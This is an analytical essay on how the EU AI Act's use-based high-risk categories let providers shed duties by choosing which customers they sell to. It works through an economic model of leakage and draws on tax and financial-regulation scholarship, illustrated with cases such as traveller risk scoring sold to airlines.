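# How Use-Based AI Risk Categories Invite Arbitrage Through the Choice of Users

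## How AI laws sort systems by use, and why the choice of users matters

A use-based AI law sets duties according to an AI system's task and setting, with little regard to how capable the technology is. The same scoring software might carry no duties when a retailer ranks its corporate suppliers but many when an employer ranks job applicants. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, is the best-known law of this kind. The legal scholar Smuha notes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* that the EU chose binding rules, whereas regulators around the world had mostly produced ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations.

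Many of the Act's categories depend on people as well as tasks. A rule may apply only when a public authority runs the system, or only when the system judges private individuals. A company can therefore partly control which rules it faces by choosing its customers. If it stops selling to the customers a rule covers, it can escape the rule's duties without changing the product. That may be a good outcome, since selling a risky tool only to people who can do no harm with it is one way to make it safe. But the remaining customers may also pose about the same risk, even though the rule doesn't cover them. This second case is called user-class arbitrage. The term adapts one from finance, where regulatory arbitrage means moving business across a rule's perimeter (the line between what the rule covers and what it doesn't) to get lighter treatment.

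### The tiers of the AI Act

The European Commission's *AI Act* page sets out four levels of risk. The highest level consists of nine banned practices, including social scoring, scraping facial images from the internet to build recognition databases, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Eight of the bans have applied since February 2025. The ninth, on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, began to apply on 2 December 2026.

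High-risk systems are the level below the bans, and the Act allows them under conditions. A system can fall into this level in two ways. The first is by being a safety component of a product under EU product-safety law, or such a product itself, where the product needs a third-party conformity assessment. The second is by having a use on the closed list in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. The list names particular uses within each area, so many AI systems used by police are not on it. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which are not binding and were released for consultation in May 2026, give software that schedules patrol shifts as an example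 of a system that would not generally be high-risk.

The Act also sets transparency duties. A chatbot should tell people that they are not talking to a human, and deep fakes need a label. According to the European Commission (2025), all other systems can go on the EU market without any requirements, although a soft duty to support the AI literacy of staff covers all providers and deployers. The Commission put these other systems at 85% of the total when it prepared its 2021 proposal for the Act. That was before chat assistants were in wide use, so the figure is a rough guide at best.

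*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) counts three risk levels instead of four, because some legal scholars deny that the transparency duties define a separate level. Those duties can overlap with the high-risk ones, and both may well apply to a chatbot that interviews job applicants. A separate chapter of the Act regulates general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chat assistants, by capability.

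### Providers, deployers and intended purpose

Most of the high-risk duties fall on the provider. The amended text of the Act reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name or trademark. A deployer is anyone who uses a system under their own authority, except in personal, non-professional activity. A software firm that sells a CV-sorting program is its provider, and an employer that uses the program is a deployer. A bank that builds a credit-scoring system for its own use is both a provider and a deployer.

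The provider of a high-risk AI system must run a risk management system, govern its training data, write technical documentation, build in automatic logging and human oversight, and give deployers the information they need. The European Union's *Article 16 Obligations of providers of high-risk AI systems* (2024) also requires the provider to have a quality management system and keep the AI system's documentation and logs. Before sale, the provider must complete a conformity assessment and attach the CE marking, which shows that a product meets EU requirements.

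Whether a system is high-risk under Annex III depends on its intended purpose. This is the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions, as described in the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documents. If the intended purpose includes none of the listed uses, the system can't be high-risk under Annex III, whatever else it could do. The provider makes this assessment itself before the system goes on the market, and national market surveillance authorities supervise it.

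Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a provider cannot avoid the high-risk category just by excluding a use in its terms of service if its examples or product positioning promote that use. A system that the provider presents as broadly applicable also counts as high-risk unless the provider consistently limits it. So a provider that wants to avoid the category has to describe the system's limits concretely and coherently across all its materials. Limiting the system to one type of customer is about the easiest such limit to write down.

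None of the high-risk duties applies yet. Most were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Legislators cited late technical standards and the slow set-up of national authorities. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and only one of the standards had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated that month. The transparency duties still took effect on 2 August 2026, as the law firm Cobalt notes.

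The Omnibus also clarified a grace period. A provider that has lawfully placed even one unit of a system on the market before the relevant date can keep supplying that type without meeting the high-risk duties, as long as the design doesn't significantly change. For systems meant for public authorities, this exemption ends on 2 August 2030, so the timetable also depends partly on who the users are. Because the high-risk duties have been delayed, any provider that narrows its customer base today to escape them is doing so before they apply, and no authority has yet been able to challenge such a move under them.

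### Three ways the user enters a rule

Gasiola and colleagues describe the uses in Annex III as combinations of a purpose, an AI capability and two elements about people: the deployer and the subject, meaning the person the system is applied to.

The deployer's importance is clearest in border control. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft guidelines, border and migration uses count as high-risk only if the system is for use by or on behalf of competent public authorities or EU institutions. The law-enforcement category works similarly. The European Commission gives the example of an accounting firm that uses an AI system to meet its duty under EU law to detect money laundering. The firm acts on its own behalf, so the system is not high-risk under the law-enforcement heading, even though the police might want a very similar one.

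Who is exposed to the system can matter just as much. The Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical and safety uses, but a system that analyzes customers' voices to measure their satisfaction is classed as high-risk and allowed under certain conditions. Similarly, a system that assesses the creditworthiness of private individuals is high-risk, while one that assesses only companies from their balance sheets is not.

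The Act does not apply to AI systems exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whatever kind of organisation carries out the work, or to systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Because the first exemption requires an exclusive purpose, a firm that sells one image-recognition system to both an army and a police force would presumably be exempt only for the army's use.

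In practice, it can be hard to separate the user from the purpose. A system for finding people at sea can fall under the border-control heading if its provider intends it for border control, but not if the provider intends it exclusively for search and rescue. Often the simplest way for a provider to show which purpose it intends will be to say who the customer is.

### The airline case

Suppose a company builds a tool that calculates a risk score from a traveller's personal history, travel patterns and watch-list matches. Border guards use the score to decide whom to send for further checks. The European Commission's *Migration, asylum and border control management* page gives almost exactly this tool as an example of a high-risk system. The civil liberties group Statewatch reports that eu-LISA, the EU agency that manages policing and migration databases, is building tools to profile and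 assess travellers by algorithm.

If the company wants to avoid the high-risk duties, it has few options besides changing which customers it sells to. Adding a human reviewer won't help, because on the Commission's reading human involvement doesn't change what a system is for. Splitting the tool into modules that look harmless individually won't help either, since the Commission would assess the combination as a whole. Article 6(3) of the Act lets a provider exempt a listed system that does only a narrow procedural or preparatory job, but this exemption never covers a system that profiles people, and a personal risk score is profiling.

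So the company sells the software, unchanged, only to airlines for their own purposes. Its contracts exclude border forces, and its brochures show check-in desks. Airlines have reasons to buy it. A carrier can face fines or the cost of a return flight when it brings in a passenger without the right papers, so it would like to know about such passengers before take-off.

Under the draft guidelines, a private firm acts on behalf of an authority only if the authority has delegated an activity to it or asked for its support in specific cases. A firm that acts voluntarily, or to meet its own legal obligations, acts for itself. By analogy with the accounting firm, the airline version of the tool would fall outside the border-control heading, and the provider would not have the duties that come with high-risk status. This is an inference from a draft, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can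 give an authoritative reading of the Act. It also assumes that the tool uses no biometric data, because using such data could bring it under another heading. Data protection law would apply to the passenger records either way.

The European Commission explains in the draft that the words "on behalf of" are meant to prevent circumvention where a provider markets a system only to certain persons while the risk to fundamental rights stays the same. But those words cover only work that an authority has handed over or requested, so they don't cover an airline working for itself.

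### Narrowing, arbitrage and evasion

How worrying this is depends on whether border authorities, the users the rule regulates, really stop relying on the tool once the provider has excluded them, and whether airlines, the users who remain, cause the same harm with it.

An airline might use the scores only to decide how many staff to put on document checks for each flight, and never share them. Border guards would no longer work from the scores, and no individual traveller would be treated differently because of their score. This is genuine narrowing, because the risk that justified the duties is gone. A regulator has little reason to object to it and some reason to encourage it.

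Now suppose the airline refuses to board passengers with high scores. Border guards still have no part in it, but the traveller doesn't get into the country. How close this comes to the original harm depends on what the rule protects. The European Commission names free movement, non-discrimination, private life, international protection and good administration among the rights at stake. Part of the harm disappears, because an airline has no power to detain or deport anyone and good administration is a duty of public bodies. But a biased score discriminates as much at a check-in desk as at a passport booth, and a person who meant to ask for asylum on arrival never gets the chance. Changing the user therefore seems to remove the duties but leave most of the risk, which is called user-class arbitrage.

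The restriction can also fail on the first question. Airlines might pass their scores to border guards, who then pull aside the same travellers as before. Leakage is the share of the authorities' demand that still reaches the product after they are formally excluded. If the airlines volunteer the scores, the arrangement may well comply with the letter of the rule, because voluntary action counts as acting for oneself. But it still defeats the rule's purpose, which tax lawyers call avoidance, and it is another form of user-class arbitrage.

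If the border force has asked for the scores, however, the airline is acting on the authority's behalf. A provider that designs and sells the tool for that arrangement intends it for border control, whatever its brochures show. If the provider still skips the high-risk duties once they apply, it breaks the rule, which is evasion rather than avoidance. If the provider knew nothing of the arrangement, Article 25 of the Act can shift its duties to the customer when the customer has changed the system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk.

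Actual cases will mostly be messier than these. Leakage can be slight or nearly total, and one airline might use the scores for staffing while another uses them to refuse boarding. Neither question is about motive, which is deliberate. Providers generally have an incentive to seek a lower risk classification, because obligations grow with the assessed risk. Gasiola and colleagues point this out and warn of "risk hacking", in which providers manipulate the measurable features of a system to avoid a high-risk classification. But the company in the example might have picked airlines because they pay faster than governments, and outsiders seldom see the internal documents that would show why. Evidence about who uses a tool, and what then happens to the people it scores, is usually easier to find.

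## Theory: when a provider gains by limiting its users

Whatever a provider's motive, outsiders can often work out whether it had an incentive to drop a class of customers. A provider that drops customers loses their revenue but avoids the cost of the duties that come with them. With leakage, it loses only part of that revenue.

### A small model

In the example of the traveller-scoring tool, suppose that border forces are the only customers whose use brings the high-risk duties. Let R be what the company would earn from them after the ordinary costs of making and selling the software, and let C be the cost of complying with the duties. If the company serves border forces openly, it earns R − C from them.

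The company can instead exclude them formally. A share L of their demand still reaches the product, for example through airlines that buy the tool and pass on the scores, so the company keeps LR. But an authority might decide that the restriction is a sham and fine the company. The expected penalty P is the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it. Exclusion therefore earns LR − P. Sales to everyone else are the same in both cases, so they don't affect the comparison.

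The company gains by excluding border forces when LR − P is greater than R − C. Rearranged, the condition is

C > (1 − L)R + P

The left side is what exclusion saves. The right side is the revenue that really disappears, plus the expected penalty.

Suppose R is 10 and C is 4, in millions of euros. With no leakage, excluding border forces would lose the company 10 and save it 4, so it stays, complies and earns 6. With leakage of 0.7, it would lose only 3 and still save 4, so exclusion would earn 7 rather than 6. The company would then exclude border forces unless P is at least 1. A 5% chance of paying a fine of 20 would be just enough. With no penalty, the break-even leakage is 1 − C/R, which is 0.6 here.

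That threshold depends on how compliance costs compare with revenue. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) cites estimates that complying with the AI Act could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems, or add up to 17% to development costs. If compliance costs €400,000 and a product earns €10 million from the regulated class, leakage would have to exceed 96% before exclusion paid. For a niche product that earns €500,000, it would have to exceed only 20%. The incentive therefore looks much stronger for small products, at least if the compliance cost is mostly fixed. These estimates are only a rough guide, because they are upper figures for duties that nobody has yet had to meet.

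P is probably close to zero for a restriction that meets the letter of the rule, even if much of the restricted use continues. The AI Act sets fines of up to €35 million or 7% of global revenue for banned practices, and a lower maximum for breaches of the high-risk duties. Yew and colleagues think that high compliance costs and heavy fines together push firms towards "avoision", conduct on the border between avoidance and evasion. A firm that wants to save C has good reason to find a lawful way to do it.

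An exclusion is not by itself evidence of leakage. If R were 3 instead of 10, the company would drop border forces even with no leakage, because serving them would cost more than it brought in. The inequality also omits harm to travellers, which can persist even when leakage is zero. The model explains when a provider would exclude a class of users, but someone still has to look at what the remaining customers do with the product.

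### What the three drafting designs would change

A capability trigger makes the company pay C whoever its customers are. At leakage of 0.7, the company would earn 7 − 4 = 3 by excluding border forces and 6 by serving them openly, so it has no reason to turn them away. But it has a new reason to build a slightly weaker model that stays under the trigger. A provider that never sold to border forces may also now have to pay C.

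An anti-avoidance clause raises P. If an authority can disregard the restriction and enforce the duties the company tried to escape, the company may still have to pay the 4 that those duties cost. A one-in-four chance of that makes P equal to 1, even without a fine. At leakage of 0.9, exclusion would earn 9, compared with 6 without it, so P would have to be 3. That would require a three-in-four chance or an added fine. Leakier restrictions therefore need a larger P to deter them, though they are perhaps also the easiest to spot.

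A principles-based test mainly affects leakage (L). Suppose authorities look at foreseeable use and accept a restriction only if the provider keeps leakage below 0.2. The company could then keep at most 2 of the 10 by excluding border forces, so it would rather comply and earn 6. If it does exclude them, it has to enforce the exclusion. But the company must guess in advance what an authority will accept, and a cautious provider might give up harmless customers to be safe.

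### Why business moves across a boundary

In *The Boundary Problem in Financial Regulation* (2008), the economist Charles Goodhart describes the general pattern. He argues that effective regulation puts the firms it covers at a disadvantage to those just outside it, so business moves outside. An appendix to *The fundamental principles of financial regulation*, a report he co-wrote, explains how this happens. Effective regulation keeps firms from doing what they would otherwise choose, which usually lowers their returns. Customers and investors find better returns outside, and the regulated firms open connected operations there to win the business back. Banks did this before 2007 with legally separate investment vehicles. In a crisis, people pull their money out of the unprotected firms and rush it back to the protected ones, which makes the crisis worse.

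Regulating every financial institution alike, or none, would largely remove the boundary, but Goodhart considers both unworkable. Banning links across the boundary wouldn't work much better, because if domestic banks could not lend to hedge funds, foreign banks might, or the funds could set up their own lender.

Much of this applies to AI. Like Goodhart's banks, the company in the model compares its returns on the two sides of a line. The banks' vehicles resemble a leaky restriction because they were outside the boundary on paper, but the risk came back to the parent bank as soon as markets deteriorated. However, the rush back in a crisis has no obvious counterpart when a software firm stops selling to border forces.

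The argument also depends on how close the substitutes on either side of the line are. A saver can move money from a bank to a fund in a day, but a border force can't become an airline, and an airline may not want to share its scores. Goodhart seems to accept this, since one of his main remedies is to put the boundary where few people would switch across it. Regulation can also raise profits by making customers more confident in a product. If buyers value the CE marking, the true C is lower than the compliance bill.

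One of Goodhart's remarks makes the theory hard to test. According to the appendix, if regulated firms aren't looking for ways around a rule, that may be a sign that the rule is ineffective. Avoidance would then support the theory, but a lack of avoidance wouldn't count against it.

In the abstract of *Regulatory Arbitrage*, which TaxProf Blog posted in 2010, the law professor Victor Fleischer defines regulatory arbitrage as exploiting a gap between the economics of a deal and its regulatory treatment. The parties find a transaction that the law treats more heavily than an equivalent one, then restructure it to get the lighter treatment "without unduly altering the underlying economics". This shifts regulatory costs onto people who can't restructure so easily, and makes it harder to hold anyone to account.

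Fleischer also lists legal, business, professional, ethical and political constraints on arbitrage. In *Technology Firms and the Limits on Regulatory Arbitrage* (2019), a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Elizabeth Pollman, another law professor, also asks why companies don't do more of it when it pays. The model includes only the legal constraint, as P. The others would add to the right-hand side. The company might have to remove features that both border forces and airlines want, its lawyers might refuse to approve the contracts, and a minister might be angry to learn that the border force was using the tool indirectly. So the model probably predicts too much exclusion.

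Fleischer's definition fits user restrictions less well than it fits tax shelters. It depends on whether the economics of the deal have stayed the same, whereas the purpose of an AI law is to limit a risk to people. A company that actually loses every border force as a customer has changed its economics substantially, but the risk remains if airlines go on to harm the same travellers. A company could also keep nearly all its revenue while removing most of the danger, if the few customers it dropped were the dangerous ones.

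### Where to draw a line

Weisbach (1999), in *Line Drawing, Doctrine, and Efficiency in the Tax Law*, argues that when tax law has to draw a line between similar things, such as debt and equity or employees and independent contractors, lawmakers should choose the line by its efficiency. This often means putting it where the fewest people would change their behaviour. A continuous range of arrangements lies between the clear cases, so wherever the line goes, the arrangements on either side of it will be close substitutes, and taxpayers will change what they do to end up on the side with lower tax. Studying what the word "debt" means won't help much in placing the line, because the meaning is unclear exactly where the hard cases are.

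Weisbach's main example is the American test for whether a business owed corporate tax. Until the 1990s the test used four factors, including whether the business had centralised management and unlimited life. Lawyers could arrange these almost at will, so businesses paid for advice and awkward structures while the government collected little extra tax. The Treasury then replaced the factors with a simpler test, based mainly on whether investors could trade shares in the business publicly. This test was harder to avoid because a company that needs public investors can't easily give up traded shares to save tax. Still, Weisbach notes that companies soon used the new rules to create entities that counted as corporations abroad but not in the United States.

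This suggests that AI law should rely on a feature of the user that a provider or customer can't easily change. The name on the contract is easy to change, so who acts on the output may be a better choice.

But Weisbach's argument suits some categories better than others. It focuses on tax distinctions with little moral content, where moving the line costs mostly revenue, which the government can raise with a better tax. The line between a border guard and an airline has more moral content, because only the guard can detain someone. If lawmakers moved that line because it was easy to dodge, they might leave travellers unprotected in the cases that matter most, and no other tax can make up for a wrongful detention. An efficient line for AI would have to count such harms, which are much harder to value in money. Weisbach (2000), in *An Efficiency Analysis of the Line Drawing in the Tax Law*,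 turns the argument into a formal model, assuming that policymakers can move a boundary but can't abolish the categories. Officials who interpret the AI Act's list of uses are in roughly that position.

### Notches and slopes

The shape of a line matters as well as its position. In the model, the first contract with a border force brings the whole of C at once. Economists call such a jump a notch. *Buenas notches* (Slemrod, 2013) describes notches in tax, where a small change in behaviour causes a sudden change in the amount owed. One American tax credit gave a married couple with an income of $30,000 half of the first $2,000 they put into retirement savings. At $30,001 the credit fell to 20%, so one more dollar of income could cost them $600. A kink is gentler because it changes only the tax rate on further income, so the total doesn't jump.

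Some notches, like this one, depend on an amount, and others depend on a characteristic, which can include the buyer's identity. Firms respond to the second type by designing products that just barely qualify for the better treatment. According to Slemrod, when Chile taxed cars much more heavily than panel trucks, manufacturers soon offered a panel truck with glass windows and upholstered seats in the back. A traveller-scoring tool labelled "for airline use" may be a similar product.

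A notch distorts more than a gradual slope because a small step across it triggers the full compliance cost. Suppose a border force wants a trial of the tool that would bring in revenue of 1. Under the notch, the trial would trigger compliance costs of 4, so the company refuses, even if the trial would do some good and little harm. If the duties instead cost 40% of the revenue from border forces, the trial would cost 0.4 and the company would accept.

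That slope would not address leakage, though. At R = 10, the company would still owe 4 if it served border forces openly and nothing if it excluded them. With leakage of 0.7, it would earn 7 by excluding them and 6 by staying. The slope would have to be based on the demand that actually gets through. If the duties cost 4 at full use and proportionally less below that, the company would owe 2.8 at leakage of 0.7. Excluding border forces would then earn it 4.2, so it would do better to stay and earn 6.

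Slemrod finds that notches reduce welfare compared with smoother designs, unless they are cheaper to administer or easier for people to notice and understand. Fox and Goldin (2020) argue in *Sharp Lines and Sliding Scales in Tax Law* that lawmakers could often replace sharp lines with sliding scales in practice. It's less clear that they could do so here, because an organisation is either a public authority or it isn't. Slemrod similarly finds it hard to imagine taxing a business as something between a partnership and a corporation. A scale based on leakage would also require measuring leakage for every product, and complicated scales can cause people to misjudge what they owe. A ladder with a few steps, which Goodhart prefers to a single trigger in banking, may be a workable compromise. For instance, a provider with slight leakage might only have to keep records, while one with heavy leakage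 might have the full set of duties.

### The case for bright lines

Sharp lines survive partly because they take little effort to follow. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), Louis Kaplow explains when that benefit justifies the work of writing them. He distinguishes rules from standards by when officials decide what the law requires. With a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, they decide before anyone drives, while with a ban on driving too fast, a court decides afterwards. Rules take more work to write because officials have to study the problem in advance, but standards take more work each time someone needs advice or a court has to decide a case.

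The choice between a rule and a standard therefore depends largely on how often the situation comes up. Suppose a rule costs 100 to write and 1 each time someone applies it, while a standard costs 10 to write and 4 each time. The rule is cheaper if there are more than 30 cases. People are also more likely to find out what a rule requires, because finding out costs less, and this may bring their behaviour closer to what lawmakers wanted. By this reasoning, the AI Act has good grounds for listing uses, because every provider whose product is close to a listed use has to classify it before selling it.

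Kaplow's comparison is weaker where people plan around the law, because the number of cases is then no longer fixed. Weisbach addressed this problem in another 1999 article, *Formalism in the Tax Law*. A rule that gets a transaction wrong may do little harm while the transaction is rare. But once advisers notice that the transaction escapes tax, it becomes common. Legislators then have to patch the rule, and it begins to lose the simplicity that made it attractive. Goodhart sees the same process in banking, where regulators slowly close loopholes and firms find new ones, so the rules get more complex and are probably no harder to avoid. A short list of regulated users could also become more complex as legislators patch it.

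Even so, bright lines have an advantage when regulators are under pressure. In their report, Goodhart and his co-authors mostly prefer them to discretion, because supervisors find it hard to restrain anyone during a boom, when everything looks good and restraint is unpopular. An authority that had to judge each AI product by a broad standard could face similar pressure while the industry was growing fast.

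Lawmakers may also want some firms to leave. Goodhart would give large hedge funds the choice of accepting supervision or shrinking until they could fail without wrecking a market. Most would shrink, probably to just below the size limit. Goodhart thinks this would be "all to the good", since funds below the limit would be too small to need rescuing. Goodhart also recalls that British regulators were relieved when foreign banks financed Canary Wharf, the large office development in London, because the lending risk was no longer their concern.

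The same reasoning can favour an AI provider that leaves a regulated market. If a scoring tool isn't worth the cost of making it safe for border control, keeping it out may be just what the law was meant to do. But the hedge fund rule works because a smaller fund is less dangerous, and a customer restriction makes a product safer only when it is a case of genuine narrowing. In the Canary Wharf example, by contrast, the risk had only moved to someone else's banks.

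### How large is leakage?

A regulator cannot work out from these theories how large leakage is. In the worked example, the company does better by complying if leakage is 0.5, but by excluding users if it is 0.7. Goodhart advises putting boundaries where few people would cross them, and Weisbach advises putting lines where few would change their behaviour. To follow either recommendation, someone has to find out how many people would.

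Research on the AI Act hasn't yet filled the gap. Yew and colleagues include a strategy in their catalogue only if it complies with the letter of the Act, runs against its intent and makes economic sense for the firm. They acknowledge that such behaviour under the Act was little documented when they wrote in 2025, and they often rely on precedents from other fields. In one, a Chrysler vehicle passed through customs as a passenger car and then had its rear seats removed to become a light truck. The catalogue helps find weak points, but it can't show how often firms use them or how much demand gets through them.

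Paz (2025) makes the bolder claim in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* that risk-based AI rules tend to displace harm instead of eliminating it. The paper is a policy argument and has no data to show that displacement is the usual outcome. In the model, a provider stays and complies when leakage is low and the regulated customers are valuable.

To measure leakage, a researcher would need to know how much the regulated class used a product, or wanted to, before the provider excluded it, and how much of that use continued through other routes. Sales records would cover the first part fairly well. Use through other routes is harder to measure because a border force that gets its scores from an airline, for example, doesn't appear in the provider's accounts as a customer.

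## Legal analysis: where the EU AI Act makes duties depend on the user

A provider can escape duties by dropping a type of customer only where the law treats that customer differently. Annex III of the amended AI Act, as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, lists 25 uses under eight headings. For 11 of them, a system is high-risk only if the provider intends it for public bodies or others acting on their behalf. These are the five law-enforcement uses, the four migration uses, one on public benefits and one on courts, which also extends to alternative dispute resolution. Most of the other 14 are high-risk whoever the customer is. For example, a program that ranks job applicants is high-risk whether a bank, a ministry or a charity buys it, so its provider can't escape the duties by choosing among employers.

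The European Commission's draft guidelines give the fullest indication of how authorities may read the Act's terms about users, but they may still change. A consultation on them closed in the summer of 2026. *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a guide the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte wrote while the consultation was open, notes that there is no formal timetable for adoption. According to Freshfields, the Commission must consult the AI Board, where the member states sit, and hold another round of public comment before adopting the guidelines.

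### Migration and public benefits

The traveller-scoring tool falls under one of the four migration uses. The other three cover lie detectors, systems that help officials examine applications for asylum, visas or residence permits, and systems that detect or identify people.

Suppose a program compares an asylum seeker's account with reports about their home country and rates how reliable the evidence is. The Act classes it as high-risk if the provider intends it for an asylum office, but not if the provider sells it only to immigration lawyers, who use it to find weak points in a client's application before filing. The risk does differ in this case, because an asylum office's mistake can end in deportation, while a lawyer's mistake usually produces a worse application, which an official still has to read. Lawyers would do more harm if they used the ratings to turn clients away, though those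 clients could try another firm.

The user matters less for face recognition. Remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance by comparing them with a database, has its own entry in Annex III, and that entry does not specify a user. Such a system would still be high-risk if its provider stopped selling it to border guards and sold it to airport operators instead.

The benefits entry covers systems used by public authorities, or on their behalf, to decide who is eligible for essential assistance, including healthcare, or to reduce, revoke or reclaim it. A program that scores how urgently a household needs help with food and rent would be high-risk if a council's welfare office used it, but not if a charity used it to hand out its own money. If the council paid the charity to run the council's hardship scheme, the charity would be acting on the council's behalf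 for that work. It might then use the same program in one afternoon for both the council's scheme, where the program would be high-risk, and its own grants, where it would not.

A wrong score probably does somewhat less harm on average at the charity. Families have a legal right to state benefits, which are usually larger than a charity's aid, and a charity can't demand last year's money back. But people often go to a charity because the state has already refused them, and a family that gets no food parcel still goes hungry, so it would be hard to call the charity version safe.

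### Police, tax offices and insurers

The law-enforcement entries cover lie detectors, profiling during criminal investigations, and systems that assess the reliability of evidence or a person's risk of offending or becoming a victim of crime. The Act's definition of a law enforcement authority includes the police, prosecutors and any other body that national law entrusts with public powers to prevent, investigate or prosecute crime.

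Freshfields reads the draft guidelines as making a body's status depend on the tasks for which it uses the AI system rather than on its formal designation. This makes relabelling harder. For example, a provider couldn't avoid the category by selling to a railway operator instead of the police if national law gave the operator's security staff powers to investigate crime.

However, a test based on tasks can place some of an organisation's work inside the law-enforcement category and the rest outside it. A tax office investigates some crimes but mostly checks ordinary returns. The Act's recitals, which guide its interpretation, treat a system specifically meant for a tax or customs office's administrative proceedings as outside that category. A provider could therefore sell return-scoring software to tax offices for administrative checks only. One department would then only have to pass a file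 to another for a high score to lead to a criminal investigation, which would leave the taxpayer in much the same position as if the fraud investigators had run the software themselves.

Software that detects doctored photographs raises a similar problem. It is high-risk if the police use it to evaluate evidence in an investigation, but not if an insurer uses it to check claims for storm damage. A false alarm at the insurer usually means a refused or delayed payment, which is much less serious than a prosecution. The difference in harm shrinks when insurers report suspected fraud and attach the software's result. Under the Commission's reasoning about the accounting firm, an insurer that does this on its own initiative acts for itself rather than on behalf of the police.

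The gap is wider for live face recognition in public places. The Act bans its use for law enforcement, with exceptions for finding certain victims and missing people, preventing specific and serious threats, and locating suspects in listed serious crimes. Even then, police normally need prior authorisation from a judge or an independent authority, and national law must allow the use. A supermarket that matches shoppers' faces against its own list of suspected thieves is outside this ban, because "law enforcement" in the Act means work by the authorities or on their behalf. Its system would still be high-risk, and data protection law might well forbid it.

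A supermarket cannot jail anyone, which removes part of the danger. But its staff can call the police when the system finds a match, and officers may then question a shopper whom the software has mistaken for a thief. The ban applies to using the system, not to selling it. Because the law already makes sales to police difficult, it is especially hard to infer why a provider turns police customers away.

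### Courts, law firms and election campaigns

A system is high-risk if the provider intends it to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a particular case. The same system is not high-risk when a law firm uses it. The law firm Cuatrecasas explains that the draft guidelines exclude tools for lawyers from this category because lawyers don't act on behalf of a judicial authority.

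The distinction between lawyers and judges is perhaps the easiest of the user-based distinctions to defend. If a lawyer's software misreads a precedent, the other side has a strong reason to point that out, and the judge can reject the argument. If the judge's software makes the same mistake, the losing party may have to appeal, which takes money and time. The other side's scrutiny offers less protection when that side has no lawyer or doesn't turn up, and a busy judge copies much of the winning brief into the judgment. The software's reasoning would then have decided the case, even though the provider had sold nothing to the court.

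A provider that sold its system to private arbitrators or mediators instead of courts would probably stay in the high-risk category, because the entry also covers systems used in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution.

For elections, the risk category depends on who sees the output. The Act treats systems intended to influence how people vote as high-risk, but exempts those whose output voters aren't directly exposed to, such as tools for organising a campaign. The exemption clearly covers a program that plans canvassing routes, but not one that writes persuasive messages and sends them to voters.

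The provider could instead remove the send button and sell the writing program to campaign staff as an internal drafting aid. Staff would paste the messages into emails, perhaps after changing a word or two. Voters would read almost the same text as before, so the risk of manipulation would hardly fall. The provider might argue that voters are exposed only to the campaign's email. That argument looks weak if the provider advertises the program for drafting messages to voters, but a tool with a vaguer description would be a harder case.

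### Emotion recognition at work and elsewhere

A call centre recording contains the voices of both agents and customers, and the EU AI Act's rules on emotion recognition treat the two groups differently. The workplace ban protects the agents, but the employer may run the same software on the customers' voices, subject to the high-risk duties. To move from the banned use to the permitted one, the provider might have to change little more than which audio channel the software analyses.

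There is a good argument for this line, since a customer who dislikes the software can hang up, while an agent who objects to it may lose their job. But a manager could rank agents by how angry their customers sound, which would put the agents under much of the pressure that the ban was supposed to prevent. This ranking would probably count as monitoring and evaluating workers, which is itself a high-risk use. The provider would then face duties instead of a ban, so it could sell the software but would still have compliance costs.

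The definition of emotion recognition also requires biometric data, such as a voice or a face. Software that guesses an employee's mood from the wording of typed messages falls outside it, even at work. A provider may therefore find it easier to avoid the rules on emotion recognition by changing the input data than by selling to different customers.

### Military, research and personal use

Some exclusions remove a system from the Act altogether. They rest on quite different reasons, and low risk is only sometimes one of them.

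Software that searches phone and travel records for possible terrorists would be a high-risk system under the EU AI Act if a police unit used it to profile suspects, but would fall outside the Act if an intelligence service used it exclusively for national security. Someone wrongly flagged by the software is probably no safer when the intelligence service uses it, and may find it harder to learn about the mistake or challenge it. The exclusion exists because EU law leaves national security to the member states, so the EU could narrow the gap a little with better drafting but could hardly close it by rewriting a list of uses.

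The exclusion covers only systems used exclusively for the excluded purpose, which in principle prevents it from covering other uses. If the intelligence service lends its software to ordinary detectives, the Act applies to that use, though a market surveillance authority might never find out about it.

The Act excludes systems built solely for scientific research. It separately excludes research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Suppose a program watches students through their webcams to detect cheating. A university team that tries it on paid volunteers is outside the Act, while a school that uses it in real exams has a high-risk system. The volunteers lose nothing if the program wrongly accuses them, so the risk is much lower than when accusations affect someone's grade.

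Yew and colleagues point out that the exclusion for scientific research doesn't clearly rule out commercial research. A company could classify work as research while expecting some of it to reach its products, and the same team sometimes does both research and product development. They also cite known cases where datasets released only for research ended up in commercial use, though these cases don't show that companies have used the AI Act's exclusion for this purpose.

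Personal use works differently, because the exclusion releases only the person using the system. A homeowner who uses a face-recognition camera at the front door for purely private reasons has no deployer duties, but a shop using the same camera does. The homeowner's camera usually scans fewer people and has less serious consequences, though the effects may be more serious for a neighbour who walks past it every day. The manufacturer is a provider in both cases, and selling to hobbyists doesn't remove its duties unless the product also stops matching a high-risk use.

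### Business borrowers

The high-risk category for credit scoring covers systems that assess natural persons, meaning human beings, but not systems that assess only companies. A system that assesses both is high-risk, so a provider can't avoid the category by adding some company customers.

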